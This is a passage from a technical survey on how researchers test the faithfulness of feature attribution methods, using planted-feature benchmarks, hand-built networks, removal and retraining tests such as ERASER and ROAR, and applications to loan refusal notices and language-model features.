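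A narrow interval also doesn't show whether to use conditional or interventional scores. In another simulation, an input that the model didn't use had a correlation of 0.8 with one it did. The unused input's conditional score was significantly above zero in all 60 runs, while its interventional score was significant in only 5% of them.

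## Tests on models whose inputs' roles are known

Researchers could check attribution scores directly if they knew which inputs a model used. They can generate data from a known rule, train a model until it is accurate, and see whether the scores highlight the inputs in the rule, but an accurate model doesn't have to follow the rule that produced the labels.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes data in which the label depends only on features A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model trained on this data may use C and D and still be very accurate. Scores that highlight C and D would then be faithful to the model, but they would fail a comparison with the labelling rule.

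In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the label, but their network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Another team had built a benchmark of dog and bird images whose backgrounds always matched the label, and treated the background as the only correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on that data and found that it was accurate when shown only the backgrounds and also when shown only the animals.

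### Planting a feature that the model needs

In the bird experiment from the first section, Zhou and colleagues reassigned the labels at random and changed only the positive images, so a model could predict the labels only from the change. More generally, they keep each label with probability r and otherwise flip it, so a model that uses only the original image can expect an accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). A model that does clearly better must be using the change. When r is 0.5, the limit is 50%, and the chance of guessing 95% of 200 test images correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

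They trained 100 networks with r at 0.5, each on two similar species and one of five changes: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks were more than 95% accurate. For these, the researchers measured the share of attribution inside the region where the change could appear:

Attr% = Σ_region |sᵢ| / Σ_image |sᵢ|,

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. The region counts even in images without a watermark, because a network can predict "negative" from the watermark's absence.

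The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, where random scores would have given 40%. Watermarks were often easier to detect when present than when absent, so a heat map may be especially misleading about a negative prediction.

A target of 100% is slightly too strict. High accuracy shows that the planted feature determines the predicted class, but the rest of the image may still shift the probability a little. Attr% also adds up absolute values, so random errors in thousands of irrelevant pixels lower a method's score.

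When r is above 0.5, the bird also helps to predict the label and can receive some of the attribution. For a perfect model, accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the planted feature and at most r with the bird alone. The planted feature therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 1 − r if it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives it a Shapley share of at least 1.5 − r of the total gain, or 70% when r is 0.8. SHAP's scores fell as r rose for watermarks but not for the other changes. Zhou and colleagues find this concerning, but their formula divides accuracy while SHAP divides the model's output, so the two needn't match.

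They also tested attention weights, on 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles, but the articles got only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. Over 11 training runs, these articles got an average of 12.0% of the attention, while the irrelevant articles in the first half got 12.6%. One likely reason is that the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it computes the attention weights.

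In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) kept the original task and added a shortcut to it. They inserted made-up tokens into copies of real texts, labelled the copies according to those tokens, and added them to the original data, enlarging each dataset by 20%. In the simplest version, one token determines the label. In the others, the label depends on a token only if a second one is also present, or on the order of two tokens. Models trained on the mixed data correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts with a shortcut, while models trained only on the original data correctly classified 50%.

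The measure was precision, the fraction of the top one or two tokens that were planted. These are the results for short film reviews with two kinds of network, an LSTM, which reads a text in sequence, and BERT, an early transformer:

| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
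| Length of the gradient vector | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-token baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The plain gradient was the best method for BERT and the worst for two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. For the single-token shortcut in BERT, changing the baseline from a mask token to a vector of zeros lowered the precision of integrated gradients from 0.71 to 0.29.

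For the two-token shortcuts, the accuracy checks cannot show whether a network uses both tokens. Every text in the synthetic test set contains both, so a network that used only one could still pass, and a faithful attribution method would then have a precision of 0.5.

### Setting the weights by hand

Some researchers avoid this uncertainty by choosing the network's weights themselves. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) built two networks that check whether a string contains any of four letter sequences, such as an *a* followed at any distance by a *b*. One network counts letters, and the other moves among a fixed set of states. They classify every string identically, but their heat maps differ radically. For the string *acb*, gradient × input credited both the *a* and the *b* in the counting network, but only the *b* in the other.

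Even with hand-set weights, the correct score can be debatable. In the input *aacb*, either *a* forms a sequence with the *b*. Hao expected both to get credit, but occlusion scored both 0 in the counting network. Leave-one-out does the same with any redundant inputs.

Zhang and colleagues built a network for images, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Each image contains coloured patches on a plain background, and the task is to name the patch colour that covers the most pixels. For each target colour, the network computes

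max(0, m_R + m_G + m_B − 2),

where m_R is 1 if the pixel's red value matches the target and 0 if not, and m_G and m_B do the same for green and blue. The result is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the count is the logit for that colour. A pixel of the target colour therefore raises the target's probability, a pixel of another patch colour lowers it, and the background has no effect.

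To compare a heat map with these known roles, they scale the scores to between −1 and 1 and compute

precision = Σ |aⱼgⱼ| / Σ |aⱼ| and recall = Σ |aⱼgⱼ| / Σ |gⱼ|,

where aⱼ is a pixel's score and gⱼ is 1 if the pixel is relevant and 0 if not. Suppose three relevant pixels score 1, 0.5 and 0, and a background pixel scores 0.5. Precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.6. A method passes if its F1 score is at least 0.5.

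| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | Ignoring signs | Positive or negative contributions separately |
| LIME | With two ways of dividing the image into parts | With a third way |
| Integrated gradients and occlusion | With the true background as the baseline | With a black baseline |
| Grad-CAM and two methods that learn a mask, IBA and ExPerturb | Positive contributions, compared with a blurred map of the relevant pixels | Not tested on negative contributions |

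DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, although it is meant partly to distinguish positive from negative contributions. The baseline result is also a reason for caution in practice. The true background was a very dark grey (red, green and blue values of 20 out of 255), so a black baseline was only slightly wrong. For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows the right baseline.

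### Making influence impossible

A third approach keeps a trained network's weights but cuts some of its connections. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arrange four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid. In their DiFull test, each photograph passes through the network separately and has its own classification head, so the other three can't affect its class scores. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, which reveals whether a method merely highlights anything that looks like that class.

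The measure is the share of positive attribution that falls within the one photograph that could have influenced the score. Attribution spread evenly across the input would give 25%. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 attributions per method on VGG11 and ResNet-18, two networks trained on ordinary photographs.

Gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients were nearly perfect, and occlusion did well. Grad-CAM also highlighted the disconnected photograph of the same class. It computes one weight for each of the network's feature maps and applies it to the whole grid, so it highlights similar features wherever they occur. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the results, located the right photograph well about half the time and was noisy otherwise.

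Gradient methods easily pass this test because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is always zero. Gradients multiplied by random numbers would pass too. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't measure how well a method distributes scores within the right photograph.

The ranking changed in an older grid test, which leaves the connections intact and counts all attribution outside the correct photograph as an error. Grad-CAM did well on this test and gradient methods did poorly, but Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of the network. Gradient × input and integrated gradients did about as well when Rao and colleagues applied them to the same late layer. The older test can also penalise faithful scores, since features of one dog may raise the model's score for another breed.

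### Agreement with a model's coefficients

Some models, such as logistic regressions, need no special construction because anyone can read the weight of each feature. Agarwal and colleagues call agreement between an explanation and these weights "ground-truth faithfulness". This measure doesn't use the true labels, so if the model has learned a large weight from a coincidence in the training data, an explanation has to reproduce that weight to score well.

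Suppose the three largest weights are income (+3), debt (−2) and age (+1), and an explanation's top three features, in order, are income (+), age (−) and debt (−).

| Measure | Share of the top features that match in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Identity | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Identity and position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Identity and sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Identity, position and sign | 1/3 |

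Two other measures compare rankings: rank correlation and the share of feature pairs in the right order. These are some of the results for a logistic regression on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity loans with 23 features:

| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.946 |
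| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.291 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.291 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.002 |

In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so it must get a perfect score on this test. SHAP scores barely better than random because it also multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average. An applicant with an average income therefore gets 0 for income, however large that feature's weight. That 0 correctly measures how far income moved the prediction from the average, but the test compares attributions with the weights alone. Integrated gradients normally include a similar multiplication, so their perfect score almost certainly means that OpenXAI's version leaves it out.

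For more complex models, Agarwal and colleagues generate data in well-separated clusters and choose at random which features determine the label in each. All the features are independent within a cluster, so none can stand in for another as C and D could for A and B. They prove that any accurate model must then use the chosen features. (OpenXAI's prediction-gap metrics work differently, by altering inputs and measuring the change in the prediction.)

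### Human annotations and object boxes

Many evaluations compare scores with what people consider relevant. ERASER, a benchmark for language models, includes the passages that people marked as evidence for each answer. Image benchmarks often use a box around the object. Sarpong and Commey report that methods that do well on tests of the model's behaviour often still fail to identify the words people marked in ERASER. This failure is a fault in the methods only if the models used those words.

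Tests that score a heat map by the share of its attribution inside a box around the object measure plausibility. For the bird classifier that depends on a watermark, a perfectly faithful heat map puts no attribution in the box if the watermark lies outside it, so it fails the test. If the box covers 30% of the image, a uniform map scores 30%. An outline of the bird, drawn without running the model, scores 100%.

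Tests based on grammar rules have the same limitation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) includes an annotated dataset for subject–verb agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are", "keys" should determine the form of the verb. But a language model might be responding to something else, so a low score for "keys" could mean either that the attribution method is wrong or that the model didn't rely on "keys".

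### From test models to large trained models

Failure on a test model is more informative than success, because it shows that a method is unreliable for at least one network, whereas passing is only weak evidence that the method works on others. Zhang and colleagues therefore present their test as a sanity check and acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. For example, it responds to exact colours, which may make it unusually hard for methods that depend on gradients. The results for BERT and the LSTM also show that the ranking of methods can differ even between two trained networks with the same shortcut.

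Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining the real model, developers train similar models that are guaranteed to use a known feature and check that the attribution method highlights it. This tests the method on the right kind of network, but the planted feature may still be simpler or more conspicuous than the artefacts that developers are looking for.

Attribution methods may succeed on some tests because the feature they should find is conspicuous. *Feature salience* tested this with models trained on three sets of cat and dog photographs. In one set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, so it was uninformative, and in the third, no image had it. Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever set the model was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image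 explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

A method that highlights every watermark would do well in a planted-feature test without detecting that the model relies on watermarks. Zhou and colleagues partly checked for this by also measuring attribution during training, as accuracy rose and the networks came to depend on the planted feature. Only SHAP's attribution to watermarks rose consistently. For other combinations of method and planted feature, the trend was weak or noisy.

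The cat and dog experiment doesn't prove that the scores were unfaithful, however, because the watermark affected the output even of models trained without watermarks. Their AUROC was 0.90 on plain images and 0.85 on the test set where most dogs and few cats had a watermark. Stronger evidence comes from a version with inverted colour values, in which dark pixels have the larger numbers. The models were about as accurate as before. But whichever training set was used, two of the five methods now gave the watermark *less* importance than the same area without it, so their scores depended partly on how the image was encoded.

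Newer benchmarks extend known attributions to other kinds of data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses synthetic tables with a known attribution for every example. It measures, among other things, the share of attribution given to pure noise, and its proposed method had the lowest share in every synthetic setting. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cover black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in nine common methods. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts, such as beaks and wings, determine the class.

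In that framework, the known attribution of a part is the drop in the model's output when that part is removed. This drop comes directly from the model, so it avoids the problem of unused features. But it is also a leave-one-out score. If either the beak or the wings alone were enough to identify a bird, both would have a known attribution of 0, and correct Shapley values would count as wrong.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested scores for internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small instead of scores for words. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any time. Pairs of texts that differed only in a small, known change showed which features the scores should pick out. The methods detected inserted sentiment with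 an AUROC of 0.792 and deleted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.520, barely above guessing. As with the watermarks on the bird photographs, it was easier to detect that something was present than that it was absent. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, so these figures may not hold for the models people use now.

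## Tests that remove inputs and watch the prediction

Nobody knows in advance which inputs a large trained model uses, so researchers often check attribution scores by experiment. They remove the highest-scoring inputs, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. These tests can be run on the same model that people want to explain. But there are many versions of the test, and two versions can give different results about which explanation is more faithful, even when every measurement is exact.

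### The main measures

Let s(x) be the model's score, usually a probability, for the class it predicts from the full input x. The class stays fixed while the input changes.

A *deletion curve* plots s as inputs are removed in order of their attribution scores, highest first. An *insertion curve* starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the inputs in the same order. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, who proposed this pair of tests in *RISE* (2018), summarise each curve by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives the example of an albatross photograph with a deletion area of 0.27. If the probability stayed at 1 and then dropped straight to 0, this area would mean that the model stops recognising the bird once 27% of the pixels are removed. A curve that falls gradually can have the same area.

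DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for a set of selected words R:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should lower the model's score. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the important words alone should keep the model's score up. If a method scores every word, R is the top-scoring words, limited to the number people mark on average in that dataset. Another version averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

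Agarwal and colleagues measure *prediction gaps* by altering features instead of removing them, adding random noise to continuous ones. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average absolute change in the predicted probability after altering the top k features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same average after altering all the other features. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

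All these measures depend only on the order of the scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, give the example of three features that one method scores 1, 2 and 3 and another scores 1, 1.1 and 100. The deletion curves are identical, although the second method attributes nearly everything to one feature. *Infidelity* does take the sizes into account:

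infidelity = E[ ( Σ φᵢ − [ s(x) − s(x without the removed inputs) ] )² ],

where the sum runs over the removed inputs, φᵢ is the attribution score of input i, and E averages over a chosen mix of removals. It should be low, since the scores of the removed inputs should add up to the observed drop.

DeYoung and colleagues tried their measures on several kinds of score. These are the averaged results for a classifier of film reviews, with a column for how well the scores match the words people marked (higher is better):

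| Method | Match with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights matched people's choices best, a measure of plausibility, while LIME did best on both removal tests, which measure faithfulness. But LIME also computes its scores by removing words and watching how the prediction changes, so it has an advantage on those tests.

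### The predicted class or the true label

All these measures normally track the score of the predicted class, so they need no labels. Some researchers track the true class or the model's accuracy instead, and this can reverse the result when the prediction is wrong.

In the first section's example, a healthy patient's note raised the probability of cancer from 0.3 to 0.8. An explanation that selects the note has a comprehensiveness of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The positive score is correct because the note produced the prediction. If the target is the true class, "no cancer", the comprehensiveness is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. Removing the note also raises accuracy on this patient from 0 to 1, so a test that gives higher scores for larger drops in accuracy would penalise the explanation for finding the cause of the error.

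| Test | What it normally tracks | What changes for a wrong prediction if the target is the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion curves | The predicted class's probability | With two classes, each curve turns upside down and a good area becomes a bad one |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | The predicted class's probability | With two classes, the sign reverses |
| PGI and PGU | The absolute change in the predicted class's probability | With two classes, nothing, because both probabilities change by the same amount |
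| Infidelity | The predicted class's score | The attribution scores no longer match the changes, unless they also explain the true class |

Accuracy also misses any change in probability that leaves the answer the same.

### Opposite results from exact measurements

Suppose a model's score is 0.6 if input a or input b is present, plus 0.4 if input c is present. With all three, the score is 1.

| Explanation | Score with only this input | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
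|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The explanation {a} is better than {c} on sufficiency because a alone preserves more of the score, but {c} is better on comprehensiveness because removing a changes nothing while b is still there.

Deletion and insertion curves can disagree just as badly. For the order a, c, b, the score during insertion goes from 0 to 0.6 and then to 1, for an area of 0.70, the largest of any order. Its deletion area is also 0.70, which is the highest, and therefore worst, of any order. The order c, a, b has the best deletion area, 0.57, but its insertion area is 0.63.

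Infidelity, where lower is better, can rank two methods differently depending on which removals it averages over. The leave-one-out scores for a, b and c are 0, 0 and 0.4, and the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the test removes one input at a time, infidelity is 0 for leave-one-out and 0.06 for Shapley values. If it tries all seven possible removals equally often, infidelity is 0.10 for leave-one-out and 0.05 for Shapley values.

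### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing inputs may also lower the score for reasons other than lost information. Models learn from complete images and texts, and their output can be erratic when most of the input is grey or missing.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered this way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the label information, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such pictures.

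Developers can also raise comprehensiveness scores by making a model treat incomplete inputs differently. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* put a text classifier in a wrapper that changes the output only when it detects missing words. On questions about clinical trials, the comprehensiveness of attention weights rose from 0.13 to 0.61, while the classifier's F1 score on complete texts stayed at 58.2. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, far above the 0.16 that LIME achieved without the wrapper. High comprehensiveness can therefore result from how the model behaves on incomplete texts, so using it to compare the explanations of two different models is risky.

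### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve this problem with *ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attribution scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image, for example the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

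In ROAR, a larger fall in accuracy counts as evidence of better scores, which makes it a label-based test, unlike the measures above. The experiments involved training five networks for each method and level of removal, on three sets of photographs. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, did no better than random scores. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did far better.

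But ROAR tests what a new model can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the old model used. Suppose the cancer model relies entirely on the timestamp, and an attribution method correctly highlights it. With the timestamp removed, a new model can learn to recognise tumours instead, so its accuracy may hardly fall and the correct explanation gets a poor result. A method could also get a good result by wrongly highlighting tumours that the old model ignored, because tumours predict cancer and removing them would lower the new model's accuracy.

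Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ and that accuracy may not fall until all copies of some information are removed. They argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model, but the tumour example shows how this inference can be wrong.

Their own demonstration on artificial data has a similar problem. It uses 16 features,

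x = a z/10 + d η + ε/10,

where the label is 1 if z is positive, and η is a strong noise that affects all the features. The vectors a and d are fixed, and only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain any signal. The researchers then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the order were good. With retraining, it didn't fall until the informative features began to go. They conclude that only ROAR recognises the bad order.

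However, the 12 features are suppressor variables. A linear model fitted to all 16 features normally gives them nonzero weights because they help to cancel η. The original model therefore depended on them, which is partly why its accuracy fell. The new model doesn't need them because the other four features are enough to separate z from η. The order is the worst possible for finding information about the label, but not for finding what the original model used.

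Removing inputs can also add information. Li and colleagues altered 70% of the pixels in small photographs of ten kinds of object. One version covered a circle in the centre, and the other covered the centre and a small area near the edge, whose position depended on the class. Both removed the object, but retrained networks reached an accuracy of about 60% on the first version and 88% on the second, because the position of the small area revealed the class. The original network reached only 24% and 29%.

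Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing a heat map without using the model or the data could often improve its ROAR result, even though such processing can't add information about the model. They attribute the improvement to a bias in favour of blurry maps. The bias probably arises because neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps more easily than a single large gap.

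Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify a further problem they call the *Sign issue*. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with negative scores remain. A pixel can have a negative score because it supports another class more strongly than the true class, but it can still contain information about the true class. Once the better evidence is gone, the new network learns from these pixels instead.

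They instead keep the highest-scoring pixels and remove the rest. One version retrains only the model's final layer, to save time and stay closer to the original model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They also run the opposite test, which removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores, and measure the area between the two accuracy curves. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 21.5 for ResNet-50 but 3.3 for Swin-T, a transformer. Averaging the attribution scores over noisy copies of the image raised the result to about 30 for both models.

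On smaller datasets, integrated gradients always came first, which Cai and colleagues take as a good sign because they had expected it from theory. That is weak support for the test, since a test for judging attribution methods shouldn't need to assume which one is best. The test also fills in removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients use, which may favour that method. Because the test keeps the top pixels, a leak like the one Li and colleagues created, where a gap reveals the class, makes a heat map look better, whereas under ROAR it makes the map look worse.

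### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to describe these disagreements. In their account, anyone who designs a test of faithfulness makes three choices:

- *Comparisons*: which altered inputs to run the model on.
- *Assessment*: which response from the model counts in favour of the explanation.
- *Aggregation*: how to combine the results into one number.

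They rewrite eight published measures in this form. Comprehensiveness and the average drop along a deletion curve use different comparisons but the same assessment, which is the fall in the score. PGI and PGU alter complementary sets of features, and a large change counts for the explanation in PGI and against it in PGU. *Faithfulness correlation* aggregates differently from infidelity. It measures the correlation between the summed scores of random groups of inputs and the drops caused by removing those groups. Doubling every attribution score changes infidelity but not the correlation. In the example with a, b and c, the correlation is 1 for both leave-one-out and Shapley values if each group contains one input. ROAR does not fit this form because it changes the model as well as the input.

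Shanklin and colleagues argue that these three choices stay open because an explanation made up of selected words leaves unclear what is being claimed about them. The claim could be that the prediction depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. Both results can therefore be correct, and the purpose of the explanation has to determine which claim matters. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) starts from the view that an explanation should mainly help people predict what the model will do, and proposes a test based on this instead of on the model's sensitivity to altered inputs.

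Other researchers are more pessimistic. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, who wrote in 2025 that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who in 2020 applied reliability tests from psychology and found that measures for heat maps don't all measure the same kind of fidelity.

Disagreement between the tests doesn't by itself justify the pessimism. The tests give different results even in the a, b and c example, which has no noise or unfamiliar inputs. They measure different things, so there is no single correct answer that they should all give.

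A test can be unreliable even when the claim it is meant to support is clear. A hospital that needs comprehensiveness still can't tell how much of a drop in the model's confidence comes from its response to damaged text. The wrapper that gave random words a score of 0.65 shows a fault in the measurement, whatever the test is used for. Developers who can choose the test could also pick the one that favours their explanation, so they should choose it and give their reasons before they see the results.

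### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to *adverse action notices*. When a lender in the United States refuses credit, the law requires it to tell the applicant the principal reasons. According to the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The requirement's two main purposes are to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances next time.

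When a lender refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether they would have repaid the loan. There is no true label, so the attribution scores can only be tested against the model's prediction.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing these notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among them. The factors with the largest contributions become the stated reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that this produces the same ranking of notices as a version of faithfulness correlation. A lender that uses the procedure therefore adopts a particular standard of faithfulness, even if it doesn't state one.

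The law's purposes help with one of the choices, the reference profile. A notice should show where the applicant fell short of approval, so the best reference is someone who only just qualified. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published example uses a much stronger profile, with every feature at its favourable 75th percentile.

The law's purposes don't determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

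| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

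Leave-one-out scores would solve this case, but they would give two factors 0 each if either one alone were enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule. Their account is useful in practice because it identifies what a regulator would have to decide, namely whether a principal reason is a factor with a large share of the responsibility or one that would make a large difference if changed.

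### Importance without direction

Even an agreed test can give one result for the size of an effect and another for its sign. Xie and Al-Moubayed studied this for 116 internal features of GPT-2 Small, selected from the 32,768 in their sparse autoencoder. They trained two small classifiers, or *probes*, to predict from the autoencoder's features whether a film review was positive. One was linear and used all 32,768 features, and the other was a small neural network that used only the 116. They then computed SHAP values for each probe's output.

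To test the scores, they increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. These are the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects:

| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
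| Integrated gradients, neural network probe | 0.278 | −0.046 |

After a correction for multiple tests, SHAP scores had a weak but statistically significant correlation with the size of the effect, and no significant correlation with its direction. The linear probe's own weights correlated significantly with the direction but not with the size.

Averaging may explain much of the failure on direction. A linear probe's SHAP values nearly cancel out over many reviews, so the sign of their average is mostly due to chance. The results for single reviews fit this explanation. For the linear probe, among the features active in a review, that review's own SHAP values correlated at 0.144 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.311 for the averaged values.

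The SHAP scores also explain the probe, while the effects are measured in GPT-2. A feature may help the probe recognise a positive review without affecting which word GPT-2 predicts next. The correlations can therefore be low even if SHAP describes the probe perfectly, as it does for the linear probe.

### A test on sales forecasts

Most removal tests concern classifiers. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) tested a neural network that predicts a product's sales in a shop for the next 16 days from the previous 90 days of sales and promotions. The data covered 174,685 combinations of shop and product in Ecuador's Favorita grocery chain, and the test used 30 of them, chosen at random.

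Kechyn masked the inputs from highest-scoring to lowest and measured how far the forecast moved, then did the same in random order. The average gap between the two curves was 0.217 (p < 0.001). In the insertion test, which restores the inputs instead, the gap was 0.271 (p < 0.01). Repeating the calculation with five different background samples gave similar results.

The test measures how much the forecast changes, so it doesn't show whether the highest-scoring inputs made the forecast more accurate. Checking that would require comparing the forecasts with actual sales before and after masking. Because a forecast has no predicted class, upward and downward changes count equally.

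The gaps varied widely between products, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If they were normally distributed, the attribution order would do worse than a random order for about a fifth of products in the deletion test and a quarter in the insertion test. Random order is also an easy baseline to beat, and ranking the days from newest to oldest, without using the model, might beat it too.

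Kechyn's main proposal is a method that reveals groups of inputs, such as "recent trend" and "promotion", in a fixed order and records how the forecast changes after each one. The contributions always add up to the forecast, but they depend on the order, as they do for any single ordering in a Shapley calculation. The tested ranking seems to come from a different method, a SHAP estimator that scores single days, so the results don't directly support the group method.

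### Training on the removals

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to train the model on masked ones. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) starts from language models that learned to fill in masked words. Their training usually masks only 12% or 15% of the words, whereas a removal test may mask anything from none to all of them. The paper proposes *masked fine-tuning*, which trains the model to handle any combination of masked words. The same model can then be used for both prediction and the test, without retraining. The paper also uses a statistical check for masked inputs that are still unlike the training data.

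In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to a model's initial training. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that is trained to reconstruct texts with random words masked. It therefore learns that a mask means there is no information at that position. Its average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

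Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions. *Agreement* means the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of changing the input. *Validity* means the model's training included inputs changed in that way. Occlusion with an arbitrary substitute fails the validity condition, because nobody can tell whether the output changed because the word was missing or because the input was strange.

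Training on masks helps with validity, at least when whole words are masked. But Madsen and colleagues compute their word scores with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. The path from the mask to the word runs through numerical blends of the two, while the model was trained only on whole masks and whole words, which are the ends of the path.

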